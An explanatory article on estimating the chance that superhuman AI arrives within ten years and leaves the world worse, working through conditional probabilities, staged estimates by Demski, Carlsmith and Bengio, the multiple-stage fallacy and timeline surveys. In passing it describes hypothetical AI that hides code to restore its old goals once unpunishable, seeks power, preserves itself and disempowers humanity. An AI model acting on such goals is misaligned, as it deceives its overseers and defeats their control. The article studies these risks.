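# The chance that superhuman AI without guaranteed friendliness arrives within ten years and makes the world worse

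## What the forecast is about

Forecasts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) estimate the chance that people will build a machine far more capable than themselves, without assurance that it will act in their interests, and that the world will be worse off afterwards. Writers on the future of technology have argued over such estimates since about 2000, and researchers at the leading AI companies now make them too. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

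Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers and users intend; a system is misaligned where they differ. Hubinger's post forecasts the harm that a kind of AI system could do by a certain date. Its horizon, the period the forecast covers, runs to September 2036. He specified the kind of system in a follow-up, which appears in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*. He thought the risk from present models was low, and worried about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The harm is the death of every human being. Extinction is permanent, so the post implies permanence without stating it, but a forecast of any lesser harm has to state it.

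### The kind of system

CBS News describes superintelligence as an AI agent smarter than the sharpest human minds, while Hindustan Times says its abilities must far surpass those of the smartest people. AI may take years to progress from the first standard to the second, so a forecaster using the first will expect superintelligence sooner. "Superhuman AI" usually has the stronger meaning, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard that usually means an AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, though each survey defines it differently.

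Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI. Forecasters call it hard if it takes hours to months and soft if it takes years or more. The speed of takeoff can determine whether superhuman AI arrives within ten years. If AGI arrives in 2034, a hard takeoff would produce superhuman AI within Hubinger's decade, but a five-year takeoff would not.

The demanding definition may also leave out some of the danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that an AI can become "very useful or very dangerous" without matching every human capability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. A system that was superhuman at breaking into computers but mediocre at law might do enormous damage before any AI met the definition.

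### Where "Friendly" comes from

Much of the older vocabulary comes from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The original name refers to the "singularity", the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge's word for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence puts the future beyond human understanding. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, written for the institute, Yudkowsky (2001) described the aim of AI research as a "human-equivalent or transhuman mind" and asked whether such a mind would benefit the world. "Transhuman" is the older word for superhuman.

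Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI", with a capital F, as a technical term for AI systems that are advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. Courtesy alone does not make a chatbot Friendly, and Yudkowsky did not call for copying the human friendship instinct into the machine. Although he defined Friendliness by how a system acts, most of his text concerns design, because design is how a system's makers would get it to act that way reliably.

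Yudkowsky illustrated Friendly acts rather than listing them. In one example, the people of an imaginary planet quarrel over which side of the road to drive on, and the perfectly Friendly traffic controller sends cars to whichever side in fact produces fewer accidents. UnFriendly acts were easier to name, and included the behaviour of film villains such as Skynet and most cases in which an AI kills a person. He allowed for exceptions because a doctor may give a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who asks for it with informed consent. He also considered a scenario that a sceptic might raise, in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics, converts the whole solar system into computing hardware and, without malice, exterminates humanity along the way. He replied that everyone who hears the story recognises the behaviour as unfriendly, so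 an AI that fully understood human judgement of this kind might need no crude prohibitions.

The demand for a proof follows from his view that AI systems might improve far past the human level, and very quickly, because they could rewrite themselves, add hardware and run on transistors that switch much faster than neurons fire. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, and he assumed, to be cautious, that nobody could restrain the AI by force. On those assumptions, testing can't settle much, because engineers can test the current version of a system but not the one it will write after a thousand revisions. They need some reason to think that good goals survive every revision. The strongest such reason would be a proof of friendliness, which is a mathematical argument from stated assumptions that a system will not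 act against human interests.

Yudkowsky argues informally that an AI's goals can survive changes to its code, using Gandhi as an example. If Gandhi knew that a pill would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he doesn't now want anyone to die. By the same reasoning, an AI with good goals and full control over its own code should refuse any change that would spoil those goals. In 2011 Yudkowsky said he could not yet formalize this argument.

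### Two readings of "non-Friendly"

"Non-Friendly" has two meanings. The strict one covers any AI that nobody has shown to be Friendly, even if it behaves well. The narrow one covers only an AI whose goals conflict with human interests.

Suppose that in 2033 a company finishes a superhuman system using ordinary training methods, which provide no proof about its goals, and that the system spends the next century curing diseases and doing as people ask. The strict reading still counts the system as a non-Friendly AI and treats the good outcome as luck, while the narrow reading doesn't count it as non-Friendly at all.

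Either reading works if a forecaster uses it consistently. Suppose there are a hundred superhuman systems (the numbers are invented), none with a proof of friendliness. Twenty have goals that conflict with human interests, and sixteen of those twenty do lasting harm, while the other eighty do none. On the strict reading, all hundred are non-Friendly and 16% of them do lasting harm, while on the narrow reading, only twenty are non-Friendly and 80% of them do. Both readings give 16% overall. But a forecaster who combines "practically every AI will be non-Friendly" from the strict reading with "non-Friendly AI is usually disastrous" from the narrow one gets 80%, which is five times too high, even though each premise is true on its own definition.

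The narrow reading also misses some harm. Yudkowsky discussed non-malicious mistakes as failures of Friendliness in their own right. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* divides the feared routes to catastrophe into humans losing control of AI and humans using it as a weapon. An obedient system that helps a terrorist design a pathogen may have no goals of its own that conflict with anyone's interests. The phrase "without guaranteed friendliness" calls for the strict reading, which counts such a system but does not settle how likely harm is.

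### How much worse, and for how long

"Makes the world worse" is a very broad description of an outcome. It takes in at least four grades.

| Outcome | What happens | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Worse on balance | AI does more harm than good, for instance through crime, lost livelihoods or oppression | Often, given time |
| Mass death | A large part of humanity dies and the survivors keep control of their future | Not the deaths; the survivors may rebuild the rest |
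| Permanent disempowerment | People survive but lose for good the ability to steer their future | No, by definition |
| Extinction | Nobody is left | No |

An existential catastrophe is extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term covers the bottom two rows, and also mass death from which civilisation never recovers. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes. This is the event that would most directly cause disempowerment. A takeover that people later reversed would be terrible, but it would not be an existential catastrophe.

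How many people die and whether the loss is permanent are separate questions. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in the week of Hubinger's post, wrote that he expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes both statements. A forecaster who counts only extinction would exclude this scenario because some people would survive, while one who counts existential catastrophes would include it even if nobody died.

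Extinction would make the world worse, so the probability that AI makes the world worse must be at least as high as the probability that it causes extinction. Hubinger's 10% is therefore a minimum for his own estimate that AI makes the world worse by 2036. It sets no minimum for people who think extinction is very unlikely but ordinary harm is very likely. They could give the same probability of a worse world as someone who completely disagrees with them about extinction.

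The word "worse" is also ambiguous, because the forecast has no stated baseline. People who lived in comfort forever under the rule of machines might be better off than people were in 2026, but still much worse off than people who had kept the power to choose. The definition of existential catastrophe removes this ambiguity by comparing the outcome with what humanity could have become.

In conversation, people leave out most of this detail and give a "p(doom)", their probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Many people give a p(doom) without specifying the outcome or the date. Survey questions tend to be more precise. Some surveys cover AI researchers, and others cover superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range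 forecasts.

### Conditions and dates

Christiano's sentence about permanent loss of control begins with "if". It expresses a conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened, which mathematicians write P(B | A). Here A is that people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and B is that they permanently lose control of it. The chance that both happen is

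P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Someone who is 90% sure that such an AI would make the world worse, but who gives it only a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, forecasts a 9% chance of both. Quoting the 90% as that person's forecast for the decade would be a bad misreading, and an easy one to make, because people often drop the "if" when they repeat a statement. Christiano also made an unconditional statement. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His conditional "I expect" is much stronger than "meaningful risk", but the two statements are compatible because only the weaker one has to allow for the chance that nobody builds such a system soon.

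Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, declined to give an unconditional number at around the same time. Asked on CNN about the chance that AI wipes out humanity, he said that the result would depend more on the path development takes and on how people handle the dangers, according to Arab 48's *أمودي يرفض اختزال مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي في نسبة مئوية ثابتة* (2026). He said that he had used percentages in the past as a simplified way to convey that a real risk exists. His point is partly right, because an unconditional probability is an average over all the paths, weighted by how likely each one is, and it can hide a large difference between a careful path and a reckless one. But a person who can judge how likely each path is, and how dangerous, can calculate the average.

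A forecast without a date is as hard to assess as one without its conditions. XiXiDu's *What To Do* (2011), a thread on the forum LessWrong, began with an essay by the mathematician John Baez on whether to work on environmental problems or on Friendly AI. The thread turned to a remark by Yudkowsky that the odds of badly done AI wiping humanity out were "easily larger than 10%". One commenter was glad to finally see a number and listed four ways to interpret it, the weakest being that some compelling argument puts the chance at 1% or more. The commenter wanted calculations to support even that, and also wanted a date, asking whether Yudkowsky meant the next 50 years.

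Another participant accused Yudkowsky of hypocrisy for saying that he did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur, citing his earlier post on the words "I don't know". Someone replied that Yudkowsky had been criticizing the refusal to assign any probabilities at all, and that a person who doesn't know the date can still spread the probability over many years. Participants also noted that a wider spread leaves less of the probability in the near future. For example, if someone spreads a 10% chance of extinction evenly over a century, each decade gets 1%. Hubinger later put more than 10% on a single decade, so although the two figures look similar, his gives the coming decade more than ten times as much probability.

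A longer horizon raises the probability. One participant in *What To Do* began to worry about AI after realising that a small chance every year can build into near certainty. The chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet, is its hazard rate. At a constant hazard rate of 1%, the chance is about 9.6% over ten years and about 63% over a hundred. Someone replied "If independent", which is a good objection. Suppose there is a 50% chance that runaway AI is impossible, and that otherwise the hazard rate is 2%. The risk in the first year is still 1%, but the risk over a century is about 43%, and it never passes 50% over any period.

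## How a single probability is built from parts

A forecaster who can't put one number on the whole forecast can break it into events that all have to happen, estimate each one, and multiply. Let A be the arrival of superhuman AI within ten years, N that this AI is non-Friendly, H that it acts harmfully, and U that nobody ever undoes the harm. The rule for two events then extends to four:

P(A and N and H and U) = P(A) × P(N | A) × P(H | A and N) × P(U | A and N and H).

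This is the chain rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability and so holds whether or not the events influence one another. With invented values of 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 for the four factors, the forecast would be their product, 5.4%.

Each factor after the first applies to a smaller set of possible futures. P(N | A) covers only futures in which superhuman AI arrives within ten years, so its makers have less time to find a proof of friendliness than they would if it took sixty. P(H | A and N) covers only the futures in which that AI also lacks the proof. P(U | A and N and H) covers only those in which it has also done harm. In those futures the earlier precautions have failed, which is a reason to expect less of the precautions that remain.

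The ten-year limit applies only to arrival. An AI that arrives in 2035 and ruins the world in 2045 counts here, but not in Hubinger's forecast, which sets a deadline for the deaths. A forecaster who also counts temporary harm leaves out the last factor.

Splitting the forecast into parts is useful even for someone who already has a number for the whole. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of The Uncertain Future, an online questionnaire that turned visitors' guesses about technology into a forecast to 2070, explains why. If a person's impression of the whole differs wildly from what the parts imply, at least one of the two is wrong. Two people who disagree about the total can also find out which part they disagree about.

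### Two early calculations

In 2012 an interviewer asked Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Southern California, how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. The interviewer meant a self-modifying general AI that nobody had proved safe, which is close to the strict reading of "non-Friendly". Demski said such programs arguably existed already and had done little harm, so he assumed the question was about roughly human-level AI. He then named five conditions under which he thought extinction quite likely, and gave each a very rough probability.

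| Demski's condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| The AI is autonomous: it has, or forms, long-term goals | 0.1 |
| It is not socialised | 0.1 |
| It works out how to use spare computing power on the internet | 0.9 |
| It has a goal that implies human extinction | 0.5 |
| It is alone, with no peers of similar ability | 0.1 |

Demski used "socialisation" to mean an upbringing in which people withhold what the AI wants when it behaves badly, until it finds it easier to adopt goals like theirs. The product of the five numbers is 0.00045. He rounded this up to 0.001, or 0.1%, because the numbers describe one narrow scenario and he wanted to leave room for others. The interview was first published with an extra 0.1 in the multiplication, which made the answer ten times smaller, and was corrected after a reader noticed.

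Demski's 0.1% chance of extinction is conditional on somebody building badly done AI. He gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027 if no catastrophe halted progress, so his estimates imply a chance of about 0.05% at most that it would arrive by then and cause extinction.

All three of Demski's 0.1s are open to dispute. He thought industry would concentrate on systems without persistent goals of their own. Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists who developed deep learning, pointed out in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that people can easily give a system like ChatGPT agency and goals, as somebody had already done with a program called Auto-GPT. Bengio also worried that an algorithmic improvement could lift one AI well above all the others, leaving it without peers for a time. A reader of the interview asked Demski why he gave only a 10% chance that socialisation would fail.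 The AI might misjudge what people want, or it might adopt their goals while hiding code that restores its old ones once nobody can punish it.

None of these objections includes a number. Suppose they persuade someone to raise each 0.1 to 0.5, meaning that person is undecided on all three points. The product becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.056, or 5.6%, which is 125 times Demski's figure.

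A commenter on LessWrong had made a shorter calculation in 2010. The commenter first argued that a hard takeoff was unlikely, because an AI would need to double its hardware repeatedly and people could refuse to give it a credit card. Two days later the commenter added that a small change to the software, such as the number of inputs to each artificial neuron, might unexpectedly improve performance by several orders of magnitude. The commenter now gave a 30% chance that at least one of the first couple of dozen takeoffs would be hard, a 10% chance that this would happen without adequate safeguards, and a 10% chance that the AI would then go rogue. Multiplying these gives 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.003, or a 0.3% chance of a disaster like the one in *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film in which a defence computer seizes control of the world. The commenter called that risk completely unacceptable.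 Demski, whose figure was similar, thought that AI researchers were about as aware of the danger as they should be.

The commenter's 30% depends on how the takeoffs are related. The same comment gave the *first* takeoff a 10% chance of being hard. If each of 24 takeoffs had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one hard takeoff would be 92%, and the final answer would be 0.9%. To get 30%, the commenter must have thought that after a soft first takeoff, each later one had only about a 1% chance of being hard. That is reasonable, since the same facts about hardware and software would govern all of them, but it is a substantial assumption that the multiplication doesn't show.

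### Carlsmith's premises and Bengio's poll

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, and stated every condition behind his estimate. His argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, makes and carries out plans, and understands reasonably well what it would gain by having power over people. It need not be superhuman at nearly everything.

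| Premise, by 2070 | Chance, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
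| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The premises about feasibility and incentives correspond roughly to P(A) in the four-factor formula, but they concern a weaker kind of system and a much longer horizon. The premise about difficulty covers part of P(N | A). The trillion dollars of damage corresponds to the harmful action, and disempowerment adds permanence.

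Carlsmith asked readers to treat his numbers as very tentative. When he put in low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest increases in several factors can double their product. For example, raising the first five premises to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% (an illustration, not Carlsmith's own revision) and leaving the sixth unchanged gives 10.4%.

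He also regarded the product as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the six premises were false. For example, a laboratory might build such a system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for cases like this. He left out catastrophes in which an obedient AI gives power to the wrong people.

Bengio included those people in a poll that he invited experts in AI and policy to try. It has four statements, all of which assume no relevant change in regulation or in the structure of society:

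- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences will protect us from catastrophe.

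With PA for the probability of statement A and so on, the approximate risk is

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

The middle term is the chance that someone misuses the AI, someone makes it dangerously misaligned, or both. It equals 1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC), where (1 − PB) × (1 − PC) is the chance that neither happens. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8, the middle term is 0.58 and the risk is 5.8%. This assumes that misuse and misalignment are independent once A is true. If they tended to happen together, the middle term could be as low as 0.4, and if they never happened together it would be 0.7, so the risk could be anywhere from 4% to 7%.

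Bengio added that restricting access to such AI by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. That is true only if a catastrophic instruction was fairly unlikely to begin with. If ten million people have access and each has a one-in-a-million chance of giving such an instruction, somebody almost certainly will. Limiting access to ten thousand people lowers the chance to about 1%, a reduction by a factor of only 100.

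The formula gives the risk only for a world that does not respond to the danger.

### When the factors depend on each other

Carlsmith and Bengio defined their probabilities as conditional. Demski wrote his without conditions and said that he was multiplying them "naively". *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on how reliably a chain of steps solves a problem, gives limits that show how large the resulting error could be. The chance that several events all happen can't exceed the smallest of their separate probabilities or be less than one minus the sum of their chances of not happening. If the events are independent, it equals the product of their probabilities. Demski's smallest probability was 0.1 and his lower limit is below zero, so if his five numbers are unconditional, they fit any joint probability from 0 to 10%. He got 0.045% because he treated the events as independent.

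Some of the parts are probably linked. Demski observed that if an AI takes as long to mature as a person, it will probably grow up among many peers, and that this affects whether it is socialised. An AI that grows up alone should then be more likely to turn out unsocialised than AI systems in general. If its chance of being unsocialised were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the product would be five times larger.

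The Uncertain Future made the same simplification. Its model treated a user's uncertainty about each variable as independent of the rest, but a user who is too optimistic about one technology is probably too optimistic about all of them. The project acknowledged that the model therefore gave too little probability both to futures in which everything comes early and to long stagnation. For a ten-year forecast, the understatement of early outcomes matters most.

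Dependence also affects how to combine several people's answers. Bengio recommended multiplying each person's answers together first and then averaging the products. Suppose one expert gives 0.9 for arrival and 0.9 for disaster given arrival, while another gives 0.1 for each. Their products are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. Averaging the factors first would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because that method ignores that the expert who expects AI soon also expects it to go badly.

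### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that people who multiply stages nearly always get too low an answer. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The main example in *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

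A low forecast in August may have been sensible. Silver's mistake was to think that if Trump had already won four times, his chances at the fifth stage would still be no better than even. Silver certainly knew about conditional probability, but imagining a surprising success rarely changes a person's mind as much as seeing it happen. Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment raises the same problem. To estimate it well, a forecaster has to imagine a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and then judge how competent that world looks.

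Arbital lists other errors in multiplying stages. People may treat a stage as necessary when events can skip it, as Trump skipped the contested convention that was Silver's sixth stage. A motivated sceptic will also be tempted to think of more stages, and because people tend to avoid extreme probabilities, a long enough list makes anything look unlikely. For example, ten stages at 70% each give 2.8%.

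Demski suspected that he had done something like this. He admitted that he had listed factors that might reduce the risk and multiplied them together, making the estimate smaller each time, and he wondered whether he had found so many because those were what he had looked for. His 2009 estimate had the opposite problem, since he had started from the idea that AI was terribly risky and adjusted downwards. His 2012 estimate was much lower, although he had tried harder in 2009 to show that the risk was small.

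By the chain rule, splitting one step into two leaves the total probability unchanged, but a person who gives every step the same range will get a lower total. This came up in an exchange under the physicist Michael Nielsen's essay *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* Nielsen split the event into human-level AI within 100 years, rapid self-improvement given that AI, and an enormous transformation of the world given the self-improvement. He thought a reasonable person could give each of the first two a probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and the third from 0.2 to 0.9, so the product lies between 0.2% and 73%. One commenter suggested adding a step before the transformation, that the machines care about the physical world at all, and said that this would lower the total. Nielsen replied that it would change nothing, because the two new factors would have to multiply to the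 old one. The commenter answered that a person who gives every separate step between 0.2 and 0.9 would now get 0.04 to 0.81 for the pair, where Nielsen had 0.2 to 0.9.

One can test for this by redoing an estimate with a different number of steps. Carlsmith reduced his six premises to three, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He gave the agreement little weight because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. He also noted that using few or no premises can hide how many separate things a conclusion requires.

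In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defended the method after Yudkowsky called one of Kaufman's estimates an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work for him. He replied that all his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained, and that he saw only one serious route to revival, so there were no alternatives to add. He also said he was not a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the probability had been high enough. He conceded that people find it hard to imagine the earlier stages coming true, and that his first version was flawed because its many categories of "other" problems alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

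Kaufman also pointed out that Yudkowsky had offered only two examples, too few to show that a method usually fails. Businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete a process by multiplying the completion rates for each step, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the total. This is a fair answer to the claim that staged estimates never work, but businesses can measure those rates, and no such data exist for superhuman AI. In *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong contributor argued that multiplying conditional probabilities gives systematically low answers, using AI takeover as the example. The contributor was about 75% confident of being largely correct.

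Yudkowsky concludes that the methodology is "doomed" and that people should not try it, which goes further than his examples support. His examples are good reasons to distrust a low product, especially one with many stages and no extreme probabilities among them, but somebody who guesses the total directly still has to imagine the same events.

### Many routes to disaster

Demski multiplied the probabilities of conditions for extinction, but Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks survival needs many things to happen together. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, published under his forum name, So8res (2022), he put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI at over 90% within our lifetimes. He calls ruin "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several failures could be enough to cause it. On his account, a leading organisation needs a workable plan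 and enough time to carry it out. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, largely without an advanced AI to study. Managers then have to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and the team has to avoid leaking the technology to less careful groups.

If survival needs three things to go right, and each has an independent 50% chance, the chance of survival is 12.5% and the chance of ruin is 87.5%. Anyone who accuses Demski of driving a probability down by listing stages can make the same complaint about this calculation, which drives down the probability of survival. Soares anticipated the complaint and accepted that the chance of survival is higher than the product of his factors, because they are correlated. A world competent enough to solve one of the problems would probably be competent enough to solve others.

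Multiplying probabilities as if they were independent can give a very wrong answer when they are correlated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that survival needs ten things to go right. There is a 20% chance that humanity turns out to be competent, in which case each goes right with probability 0.95. Otherwise each goes right with probability 0.3. Each then has a 43% chance overall, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.02%. But the true chance of survival in this example is about 12%, nearly all of it from the futures in which humanity is competent. Listing more problems does little to settle the answer, because it depends mainly on the 20%. Soares likewise writes that his confidence would be most undermined if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AI than it appears to be about everything else, and he cites the United States government's response to COVID as a reason to doubt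 that this will happen.

One commenter objected that the list omits the premise that a rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. Including it would lower P(U | A and N and H) in the four-factor formula. Another observed that the list leaves out the possibility that early accidents provoke a huge effort to avert disaster. That possibility could lower the same factor or the chance of serious harm. Soares discusses such warnings but considers it wishful thinking to hope they would wake people up.

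Adding up the probabilities of separate routes to disaster can greatly overestimate the total, as TFD, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, explains in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. If several routes exclude one another, the chance that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities, so slight overestimates of each add up to a large overestimate of the total. If twenty routes each deserve 1%, someone who gives each of them 3%, which still sounds modest, gets 60% instead of 20%. TFD notes that in practice people rarely add the numbers up. They say that the case for disaster is disjunctive, and the overestimate stays implicit.

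Efforts to block one route can also make another more likely. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that tight restrictions on access to powerful AI may prevent misuse by criminals but can also concentrate power in a few hands. Spreading access widely has the reverse effect. Anyone adding up the risks of misuse and of concentrated power therefore shouldn't take the worst case for each, because the policy that produces one worst case tends to prevent the other.

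The four-factor formula doesn't require a choice between multiplying and adding, because P(H | A and N) is the chance of harm by any route. The formula gives the probability of the whole forecast, whereas Demski's five conditions give the probability of one way it could come true. Someone still has to estimate P(H | A and N), though, and will probably do so by thinking of particular routes.

### From a century to a decade

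Some surveys ask about the risk before 2100, which leaves open how much of it belongs to the next ten years. Take an answer of 25%. About 74 years remain, and if the hazard rate is constant throughout, the risk over ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.25)^(10/74) = 0.038,

or about 3.8%. By the same method, Carlsmith's original 5% over 49 years becomes about 1% per decade.

A constant hazard rate is a poor description of superhuman AI, however. The hazard is zero until such an AI exists, is perhaps highest soon after it arrives, and may fall again if people come through that period with systems they can trust. So the risk in a given decade depends heavily on when the AI arrives. Suppose that superhuman AI is practically certain to arrive before 2100 and carries a 25% risk of disaster whenever it does. Suppose also that it has a 0.6 chance of arriving within ten years, and that 0.7 of the disasters from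 those early arrivals happen inside the ten years. Then the ten-year risk is

0.25 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.105,

or 10.5%, nearly three times the figure from the constant rate. The 0.6 and the 0.7 are illustrations, not estimates. If only the arrival has to fall within ten years and the disaster may come later, the 0.7 drops out and the risk is 15%.

If the chance of arrival within ten years is 10% instead of 60%, the ten-year risk is 1.75%, less than half of what the constant rate gives. On these assumptions, the two methods agree when the chance of arrival is about 22%.

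The danger may also depend on when AI arrives. If AI that arrives early gives people less time to prepare, it might carry a 35% risk, and AI that arrives later only 10%. With a 0.6 chance of early arrival, the risk before 2100 is still 25%, but the risk within ten years rises to 0.35 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 14.7%.

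## The chance that superhuman AI arrives within ten years

Forecasters have more evidence about P(A), the chance that superhuman AI arrives within ten years, than about the other three factors, and they have revised their estimates of it considerably. According to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, released a model in December 2025 with July 2034 as its central date for superintelligence. In November 2026, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

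Both dates, 2027 and 2034, fall within ten years, so an estimate of the chance of superhuman AI by 2036 depends less on which date is more accurate than on whether the methods behind them work at all.

### Which milestone

Forecasts of "AGI" often refer to different achievements. The least demanding milestone in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is the Automated Coder, the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also choose and interpret experiments, well enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. That is close to superhuman AI, which would have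 to be far better than the experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the institute counts an AI as AGI only if it beats the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. The institute's own summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, is stricter and covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Under either version, an AI that did all this work at ten times the human cost would not count, though it might be just as dangerous.

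Forecast dates can differ by years depending on how AI is defined. On the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2026, the median date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from roughly equal numbers of forecasters. Some respondents to a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders pointed out that including physical jobs makes the date even later, because those jobs require robots. The *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, and Lee objects that nobody will know how to grade the prediction.

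### Asking people

Polls on when superhuman AI will arrive ask each person for a date or a probability, and usually publish the median. A median date is not enough for a ten-year forecast, because two groups with the same median date can give very different probabilities for the next decade. Headlines contain even less information. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) attributes to experts the claim that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which could mean a probability of 5% or 60%.

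TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reported early in the year that Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Those forecasts imply a chance above 50% by 2036, but the exact figure depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. A lognormal curve, which rises quickly and has a long late tail, gives about 60%.

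The LEAP panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the panel's median date is 2050. Together these imply a chance of roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050, so the chance by 2036 must be lower. The median date alone doesn't determine how much lower. A constant hazard rate would put the chance by 2036 at about 19%, and it would be lower still if the panel expected most of the progress in the 2040s.

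Polls don't show the reasoning behind the numbers, and they go out of date. The LEAP panel answered in April and May 2026, before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to revise its dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared old forecasts with results and found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress.

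### Extending a trend

A forecaster can also measure how capable AI systems have been so far and extend the trend. This is hard because models soon score nearly full marks on any one test, and nobody can compare those scores with scores on its replacement. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got around this problem. METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a software developer between one and thirty seconds to research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours. It measured each task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs for it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, and METR found that this length had grown roughly exponentially since 2019.

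The measured rate depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR is also running out of long tasks. In May 2026 it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours".

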